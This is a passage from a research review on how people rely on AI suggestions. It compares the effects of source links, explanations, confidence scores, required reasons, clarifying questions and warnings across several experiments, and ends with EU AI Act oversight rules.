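Links to sources had the effect the evidence view predicts in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025). The experiment gave 308 people eight difficult yes-or-no questions, each with a chatbot's answer, and half of the answers were wrong. Answers came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither. Explanations led people to accept more right answers and more wrong ones. Links led them to accept fewer wrong answers and more right ones, though they increased acceptance of right answers less than explanations did.

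In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) note that participants opened at least one link only 22% to 28% of the time. They suggest that the links may have helped more through the websites' reputations than through the pages' content. But a good reputation should also have made people more likely to accept wrong answers. People instead accepted fewer wrong answers, which suggests that at least some opened a link and found that the page contradicted the chatbot.

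Kim and colleagues saw this happen in a smaller study, in which 16 people used ChatGPT while thinking aloud. One question asked how many grains of rice would be on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled with each square. ChatGPT gave a wrong answer because it used the wrong board size. One participant accepted the answer at first, then checked the sources and corrected it.

In the main experiment, people also accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself than when it didn't or when they saw no explanation. In the smaller study, for example, ChatGPT had stated that Paris had hosted the Summer Olympics more often than Tokyo and also that each had hosted twice. A reader can catch such an error in seconds without knowing anything about the Olympics. But only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions. The researchers had not assigned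 these to questions at random, so people may have rejected those answers partly because the questions were easier.

Acceptance can fall for several reasons. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) separates skepticism (recognizing that an answer may be wrong), verification (checking it) and reliance (letting it affect a decision). A customer might doubt a company chatbot's account of the refund policy but act on it anyway, or reject it without checking. Nearly all of the 18 studies in the paper's main table examined reliance, but only six examined verification and two examined skepticism.

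Links work better than general warnings partly because they make an answer easier to verify, whereas a warning that a chatbot can make mistakes encourages skepticism without providing a way to check. Blanchard and colleagues reviewed one study in which such a warning made no difference to how medical students used ChatGPT's diagnostic advice. They consider it more promising to describe where a particular AI tends to fail, which gives people a reason to check some answers more closely than others.

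### Separate verdicts on each type of input

An AI that uses several types of information can show what it concluded from each. Half of the groups in the car-price experiment saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and the specifications, along with the overall verdict. Mishra and colleagues expected this to be most useful when the separate verdicts conflicted, because the conflict would warn people to look more closely.

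| | Right verdicts accepted | Wrong verdicts accepted |
|---|---|---|
| All listings, overall verdict only | 69.8% | 58.1% |
| All listings, separate verdicts shown | 74.7% | 64.2% |
| Photographs and specifications agree, overall verdict only | 70.8% | 62.5% |
| Photographs and specifications agree, separate verdicts shown | 80.0% | 75.0% |
| Photographs and specifications conflict, overall verdict only | 68.8% | 53.8% |
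| Photographs and specifications conflict, separate verdicts shown | 69.4% | 53.3% |

Instead, seeing a conflict made practically no difference, while seeing agreement made people more willing to accept the overall verdict, whether it was right or wrong. The researchers had chosen the listings so that the AI was right 75% of the time in both cases. Agreement therefore had an *L* of 1, and people should have ignored it.

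Participants had no way of knowing this, because agreement between two sources is normally a good sign and they never learned whether their answers were right. But they may have trusted the agreement too much. Both verdicts came from the same model, GPT-5.1, so they were more likely to share a mistake than the judgments of two independent appraisers. Conflicts between the verdicts were also hard to use, because nothing on the screen indicated whether the photographs or the specifications were more reliable.

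The results for wrong verdicts come from only 16 listings, eight with agreement and eight with conflict. The overall effect of separate verdicts on accuracy, about 2 percentage points, was not statistically significant.

### The documents behind a verdict

Checking a link means leaving the page and searching for the relevant passage. Warren and colleagues made checking easier by letting people open the documents behind an AI's verdict with one click, on the same screen. They asked 208 people to assess eight claims, including one that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build. For each claim, participants saw the AI's verdict of true or false and its certainty, and two of the three groups also saw a written explanation. Participants then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

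About 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three opened none. Participants used 73% of the right verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones, a gap of 38 percentage points. The gap was much wider than in the car-price experiment, but the tasks were very different, and choosing to do more research carried no penalty. Every group had access to the documents, so the study can't show how much of the gap was due to them.

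The gap was between 37 and 39 points in all three groups, so written explanations didn't clearly help or mislead people. But they partly replaced reading the documents. Without written explanations, 83% of people opened all of the documents, compared with 55% and 57% in the groups that had them. The explanations referred to specific passages, such as one stating that a windmill at a good site could generate as much energy as was used to build it within three years. A reader who doubted an explanation could check whether the passage supported the verdict.

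Participants who trusted the AI more reported using the documents less, with a correlation of −0.29. This could be deference, but participants rated their trust only at the end, so what they read in the documents could also have changed it. Someone who found that the documents contradicted the AI would have good reason to rely on the documents and trust the AI less. For one participant, distrust came first: "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed."

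In the main analysis, people who trusted the AI more also used more of its verdicts (correlation 0.43). But the paper reports negative correlations between trust and agreement with the AI in each of the three groups. The two results can hardly both be right, because the researchers formed the groups at random and found no difference in trust between them.

### Confidence scores

An accurate confidence score can be useful evidence because it gives the user the probability that each suggestion is correct. But it doesn't give them anything to check the suggestion against.

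Warren and colleagues tested how people respond to a certainty score that doesn't indicate whether a verdict is right. They chose the claims so that high and low certainty were equally common among right and wrong verdicts. Participants used 63% of the verdicts with high certainty and 47% of those with low certainty. As with agreement between separate verdicts, participants had no way of knowing that the cue was uninformative here.

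The certainty scores were also easy to misread. They reflected how evenly the model had divided its probability between "true" and "false", not the chance that its verdict was right. For example, the AI labelled the windmill claim false with 31% certainty, which sounds as if the claim was probably true.

*Enhancing Clinician Trust in AI Diagnostics* (Yu, Gomez-Cabello and colleagues, 2025) reports a far stronger effect of confidence, but a formula made the overrides that the paper repeatedly describes as clinicians' decisions. The researchers had a language model write diagnoses for 6,689 cases from old hospital records. The formula overrode 99.3% of diagnoses with 70–79% confidence, 48.1% of those with 80–89% and 1.7% of those with 90–99%.

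The formula adds up points for the model's confidence in its diagnosis, the diagnosis's similarity to the one in the patient's record, and its length. It overrides any diagnosis whose total falls below a threshold. For diagnoses that the model had rated moderately well explained, the total was:

0.6 × confidence + 0.3 × similarity + 0.1 × length,

and the threshold was 0.65. The researchers rescaled confidence to run from 0.5 to 1. At the highest confidence, a diagnosis of suitable length scores at least 0.7, so the formula accepts it even if it hardly resembles the recorded diagnosis. At the lowest confidence, the same diagnosis needs a similarity of at least 0.83. The override rate falls as confidence rises because the researchers built that relationship into the formula. The three percentages are therefore not evidence about how people respond to confidence scores.

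The dermatology study by Xu and colleagues better illustrates how little a confidence score alone can help people reject wrong suggestions. Among laypeople who saw only the AI's prediction and its confidence, accuracy still fell by 14.6 points when the AI was wrong.

### Testing a claim or restating it

A source, a document or a contradiction can expose a wrong suggestion because it gives the user something to compare the suggestion with. The highlighted path in the maze experiments did the same, since anyone could see where it crossed a wall. Separate verdicts and confidence scores, however, are further judgments by the same AI, so if it has misjudged a car, the verdicts may repeat the mistake and its confidence may be high.

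Whether an explanation helps people reject a wrong suggestion depends on what it contains and who reads it. If it quotes a document, the reader can check the quotation and its context. If it points to a mole's asymmetry, a dermatologist can evaluate that, but for a layperson it mostly repeats the diagnosis in more detail.

The subject of the suggestion matters too. No document can show whether a student will drop out next year, so adding sources should help people catch more errors about established facts than wrong predictions. Blanchard and colleagues found no study that varied the type of content within one experiment, so this remains untested.

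## Does asking users for effort or reasons help, and how should systems be designed?

Evidence on the screen helps only people who look at it, so some designers make users do something before deciding. They can ask users to give a reason for overriding a suggestion, for accepting it, or for both.

### Who has to justify what

Writing a reason takes time, which adds to the cost of whichever choice requires it. Suppose that accepting a wrong suggestion and overriding a right one each lose the user ten minutes, and that writing a reason takes two. Someone who only wants to save time should then override at these points:

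| Who must give a reason | Override when the chance of an error is above | Evidence threshold if the AI is right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 50% | 19 |
| Only people who override | 60% | 28.5 |
| Only people who accept | 40% | 12.7 |
| Everyone | 50% | 19 |

If only one choice requires a reason, people are likely to make that choice less often, whether the suggestion is right or wrong. If both choices require a reason, the extra effort doesn't favor either one. Any improvement must then happen because writing the reason made people look at the evidence or think about it.

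The size of the effect depends on the stakes. If either mistake set the user back an eight-hour day, requiring a reason that takes two minutes to write would raise the 50% threshold only to 50.2%. Required reasons should therefore matter most when mistakes are minor or affect someone other than the user.

### Reasons and passwords in prescribing

Many hospitals ask doctors for a reason only when they override an alert, but giving one can take almost no effort. In the primary care clinics that Slight and colleagues studied, prescribers chose "other" as the reason for 98 of 496 overrides of drug-interaction alerts, and typed an explanation for only 18. Poly and colleagues report that several studies recorded "other" with no explanation as a reason for overriding allergy and interaction alerts. Accepting an alert may mean finding a different drug, so clicking "other" is still easier.

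*Physicians' responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides* describes one hospital's system that blocked certain drug combinations until the doctor got a password, changed daily, from a pharmacist who explained the danger. Doctors still overrode 65.3% of the alerts, which is within the range reported for ordinary alerts. The password requirement may have prevented many overrides or hardly any, because the study had no comparison group without passwords and covered only combinations that the drugs' package inserts warn against. However, the requirement ensured that doctors who overrode an alert knew about the danger.

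Some hospitals use a hard stop, which blocks the order. Poly and colleagues think hard stops may reduce inappropriate overrides if hospitals use them judiciously. The outpatient figures given earlier suggest that hard stops would work better for kidney alerts than for allergy alerts. For every 100 kidney alerts, a block with no way around it would have prevented about 69 inappropriate overrides and 9 appropriate ones. For every 100 allergy alerts, it would have prevented only 6 inappropriate overrides and 71 appropriate ones, many of them for drugs the patients could safely take. Cho and colleagues judged kidney overrides more leniently. By their figures, the block would have prevented about 55 inappropriate overrides and 23 appropriate ones, still a far better result than for allergies.

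Designers can also make accepting easier. The blood-pressure alert in *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* came with the recommended order already ticked, but doctors who placed that order signed it only about a third of the time. They seem to have changed their minds at the signing step.

### Having to correct the error

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested a requirement that makes overriding an AI take more work. They showed 2,784 people ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a figure supposedly found by an AI, and participants had to decide whether it was correct. If they thought it was wrong, half of them only had to mark it as wrong, while the other half also had to enter the right figure.

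Participants who had to enter the right figure accepted more of the AI's wrong figures, as the researchers had predicted, but they also rejected fewer of its right ones. Their accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%, though the difference disappeared after adjustment for participants' characteristics. The study's abstract mentions that they accepted more wrong figures but not that they rejected fewer right ones.

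The requirement may have helped people tell right figures from wrong ones. The researchers scored only the last seven tables, four of which had wrong figures, so accuracy could hold steady only if the share of right figures that people rejected fell by more than the share of wrong figures they accepted rose. Perhaps some people who suspected an error looked for the right figure and found that the AI had already given it. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the figures and another correct them. That would remove the extra work from the decision, but it would also remove this chance to discover that the AI was right.

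Payment made no clear difference. Half the participants could earn a bonus of £0.75 if they were among the most accurate 10%. That is worth an average of 7.5 pence per person, or less than a penny per table, so this was a weak test of incentives. Higher stakes did reduce overreliance in the maze and film experiments, where participants were paid for each right answer.

Attitudes to AI were more closely related to performance. About 1,230 of the participants had completed a survey on AI and automation a week earlier. Those with more favorable views accepted more of the wrong figures, while the more skeptical rejected more figures, both right and wrong, and were more accurate overall. Beck and colleagues conclude that skeptics detect errors more reliably, but skeptics may have done better just because they rejected more. Four of the seven figures were wrong, so rejecting everything would have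 scored 57% and accepting everything 43%. If the AI had usually been right, rejecting more could have made skeptics less accurate.

The type of error also mattered. Participants caught 82% of misspelled or invented figures and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or row. When spotting the error required understanding the rules for counting emissions, they caught only 31%. In addition, 79% of participants rejected a correct figure that looked wrong to anyone who didn't know there are two ways to count emissions from purchased electricity. Extra effort is unlikely to help people who lack the knowledge to judge what they find.

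### Reasons for both choices

An older idea is to make people think before they see the AI's answer. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos studied cognitive forcing functions, which interrupt quick decisions, for example by delaying the AI's answer or showing it only on request. These reduced overreliance. But answering first can also make people stubborn. The endoscopists described earlier, who first diagnosed each video unaided, mostly kept their wrong answers when the AI was right.

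Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026), in *Think Before You Accept*, instead asked for reasons after people had seen the suggestions. Students in a university data science course wrote a short research proposal and received eight suggestions from GPT-4.1. The researchers told the model to make four sound suggestions and four flawed ones: an invented or misapplied theory with fake references, an irrelevant data source, a faulty interpretation of possible results, and a structure unsuited to a proposal. The main comparison covers 129 students who had to accept or reject each suggestion separately, 64 of whom also had to write a brief reason for every decision.

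| Suggestions accepted | No reasons required | Reasons required |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed | 65% | 41% |
| Sound | 81% | 86% |

Here, requiring a reason did not reduce acceptance of correct suggestions. It rose slightly, which could be due to chance, but acceptance of wrong suggestions fell too much for chance to explain. The gap between the two acceptance rates widened from 16 to 45 percentage points, and sensitivity (*d*′) rose from about 0.5 to 1.3. This is the clearest improvement in discrimination from any of these measures, and it can't come from making one choice more work than the other, since both required a reason. It could still come from the extra time students spent, or from a hint that some suggestions were wrong. The researchers point out that a hint alone would probably have reduced acceptance of correct suggestions too.

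Many of the reasons students gave were superficial. Vague approval, such as "worth adding", was the most common reason for accepting flawed suggestions. It accounted for at least 10 of at most 22 acceptances of the irrelevant data source, and at least 15 of at most 31 acceptances of the faulty interpretation. Some students gave the same reason, "Not really necessary", for rejecting every flawed suggestion.

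Students also rejected flawed suggestions for reasons that would not protect them from the next one. Only 14 of those who rejected the invented theory mentioned a factual problem. Another 18 objected only that it contradicted their argument or was irrelevant to it, so they might have accepted an invented theory that supported their argument.

Having students decide on each suggestion separately did not help on its own. Of those who did this without giving reasons, 31% accepted all eight suggestions, compared with 32% of those who could accept everything with one choice. When students had to give reasons, 16% accepted all eight, though the difference between 16% and 31% could be due to chance.

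Requiring reasons is worthwhile only if errors are common or serious enough. Among students who did not accept everything, those who gave reasons took a median of 297 seconds to decide on the eight suggestions, compared with 121 seconds for those who didn't. The requirement therefore added about three minutes per student and prevented about one flawed acceptance. But half of the suggestions were flawed, far more than students would normally see. If 5% were flawed and reasons worked equally well, preventing each error would take about half an hour of writing, which may be reasonable for drug doses but not for punctuation.

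### Questions that come before the answer

Chatbots increasingly ask users about their preferences before answering. Responding to these questions also takes effort, but users are helping the AI rather than checking it. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of such questions on 180 people, who each worked through three everyday decisions, such as choosing an apartment. Each decision had three parts, and each part had one firm requirement and one open preference. For half of the participants, the assistant first asked about their preferences on two of the three parts. Everyone received one correct response and two that each broke a requirement.

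In one case, a participant needed a smart lock installed within a week. The assistant asked whether they wanted to install it themselves, then recommended a self-installation lock that matched their preference but would take two weeks to arrive, even though the deadline was still on the screen.

| Responses accepted unchanged | No questions | Questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 61% | 76% |
| Wrong | 39% | 52% |
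| Wrong, in a part the questions touched | | 60% |
| Wrong, in the part they did not touch | | 43% |

Questions made people accept more right and wrong responses. The gap between the two acceptance rates was 22 percentage points without questions and 24 with them, so there is no sign that people became better or worse at telling right responses from wrong ones. Part of the drop in rejections of right responses was probably a real benefit, because the responses fitted people's preferences better. Requests for a different option because of taste fell from 19% to 11% of responses.

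The extra errors were mostly in the parts the questions had covered. When people asked for changes, they could explain what was wrong. They named the broken requirement in 23% of the responses with an error in those parts, compared with 37% when the error was in the other part and 38% when there were no questions. Zheng and colleagues suggest that answering a question made that part of the task feel settled. Alternatively, seeing their own choice in the answer may have made people less critical of it. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because the questions always also shaped the answer.

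People who had answered questions spent less time reviewing the responses (55 seconds on average, compared with 81), felt less need to double-check them, and were more satisfied. In contrast, Zheng and colleagues note that people rate cognitive forcing measures less favorably even when they reduce overreliance. A company that chose between the two approaches based on customer satisfaction would probably choose the one that lets more errors through.

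Participants rarely changed a faulty paragraph when they only suspected that something was wrong. After the experiment, they learned what the errors had been and reported whether they had noticed them. They left the paragraph unchanged 24% of the time when they had noticed the specific error, 90% when they had only suspected a problem, and 92% when they had noticed nothing. These reports came after the fact, but they suggest that people with doubts need an easy way to find out what is wrong.

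### Warnings

Warnings require almost no effort from users, but their effects are less consistent. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, asked people to judge whether pictures of fictitious tissue samples showed more dark or light cells. A simulated AI labeled 60 samples and was wrong on 10 of them, all with the same close mix of colors, such as 40% dark and 60% light. Some participants first learned that the AI could make mistakes.

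The table shows participants' error rates on samples the AI mislabeled and on equally close samples it labeled correctly. Participants had only two options, so these rates are the shares of wrong suggestions they accepted and of correct suggestions they overrode.

| Message before the task | Wrong suggestions accepted | Right suggestions overridden |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment: "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
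| First experiment: "80% correct" | 20% | 6% |
| First experiment: no message | 29% | 5% |
| Second experiment: general warning | 17% | 6% |
| Second experiment: no warning | 30% | 6% |
| Third experiment: general warning | 32% | 5% |
| Third experiment: no warning | 35% | 3% |

Warnings reduced overreliance in the first two experiments without clearly increasing rejection of right suggestions. In the third, the same general warning that had worked in the second made no clear difference while people were using the AI. The researchers conclude from the first experiment that stating the error rate works better than stating the accuracy, but the two informed groups did not differ significantly from each other. Only the "20% wrong" group differed significantly from the group with no message, and only in the second half of the AI-assisted task.

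In the third experiment, a group that worked without the AI misclassified only 4% of the samples that the AI mislabeled for the others. Participants who saw the AI's labels accepted about a third of its errors, with or without a warning, even though the evidence was visible and took seconds to check. This strongly supports the view that a displayed suggestion can replace people's own judgment.

Some of the damage lasted after the researchers switched the AI off. People who had used it without a warning then misclassified 24% of these samples, while people who had used it with a warning misclassified 15% and people who had never used it misclassified 6%. Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning gave some protection, because the warned group did not do significantly worse than the group without AI. But the warned group did not do significantly better than the unwarned group either.

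The students in Tao and colleagues' study also saw a note that AI content can include mistakes, but those who did not have to give reasons still accepted 65% of the flawed suggestions.

### Design rules by category

Effort seems most useful when it leads people to the evidence. Looking up the right emissions figure can show that the AI was right after all, and explaining a decision can lead a student to reread the suggestion. But choosing who will install a lock doesn't help people check when it will arrive.

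The table applies this to five categories. The costs are rough estimates, and the last column separates tested rules from inferences.

| Suggestion | Evidence that would expose an error | Who holds it | Cost of a check | What the interface should do | Support for the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medication alert | For an allergy, later doses without a reaction; for the kidneys, a recent test | Mostly the system | Seconds if the alert shows it, minutes if the doctor has to open the chart | Drop alerts that the record refutes, show the evidence in the rest, and block only dangerous orders that are rarely justified | A hospital tried passwords, but without a comparison group; the rest is inferred |
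| Factual claim | A source that contradicts it, or a reference that does not exist | The system can find the source, but the user has to read it | Under a minute with the passage on screen, much longer without | Show the passage and ask whether it supports the claim | Tested in part: links and written reasons each reduced acceptance of wrong claims |
| Code refactoring | An input on which the old and new code behave differently | The system can run both versions; the developer knows what the code should do | Minutes of computing, or hours of reading | Run both versions, show any differences and split large changes into steps | Reviewers ask for small steps; the rest is inferred |
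| Harsh mark | The number of right answers | Both the teacher and the system | Seconds | Have the teacher count the right answers before showing the AI's mark, and ask for a reason whichever mark the teacher chooses | Inferred from the grading experiment |
| Style edit | The writer's purpose and voice, and the conventions of the form | The writer | Seconds for a phrase, minutes for the structure | Show the original beside the edit, and ask for a reason only when the structure changes | Tested for structure, where reasons reduced acceptance of bad advice; inferred for wording |

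If the system has the evidence, it should check it before interrupting anyone. A doctor shouldn't have to explain why a patient can take a drug if the record shows that the patient took it last month without a reaction. But the system should still show a kidney alert, even if the patient has tolerated the drug before.

For factual claims, asking users a specific question is likely to work better than giving them an empty box for their reasons. The students who rejected the invented theory mostly asked whether it suited their argument, and a question about whether the source existed would have directed them to the problem. Tao and colleagues recommend prompts of this kind. In a pilot for the study of clarifying questions, only one of 21 people identified a factual error, while six identified a broken requirement. People may therefore need the most help with facts.

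Refactoring is harder because a difference in behavior is not always a mistake. The system can show that the new code returns a different result, but someone who knows the project has to decide whether that matters. Like other tests, running both versions reveals differences only on the inputs tried.

For marks, it matters that teachers must give a reason whether they keep or change the AI's mark. If they had to justify only changes, they would probably let more of its harsh marks stand. Teachers who count the right answers first may stick to a wrong count, but mistakes are unlikely when counting right answers on a list.

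Style edits are the only suggestions for which users already hold nearly all of the evidence. People quickly spot phrasing that isn't theirs, as the interviewed writers did, so requiring a reason would only slow them down. Suggestions for a new structure or topic are different, because the writer has to remember what the piece was for to judge them.

### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can decide, in any particular situation, not to use the system or to disregard, override or reverse its output. Providers must also enable those people to stay aware of automation bias.

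These rules do not apply yet. The Act originally set August 2026 as the date for many high-risk systems, but a 2026 amendment postponed it. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the high-risk rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. Marking students' work normally falls under the first date, and AI in a medical device under the second. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the amendment mostly delayed the rules and left excessive demands on high-risk systems in place.

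Article 14 gives people the power to override, but it doesn't set a standard for how well they must use it. A system could meet the requirement on overriding even if its users accepted most of its errors. Judging by Vicente and Matute's third experiment, a warning about automation bias wouldn't be enough to prevent this. Technical standards could eventually define adequate oversight, but by October 2026 only one of those requested for high-risk systems had appeared, and it covers quality management.
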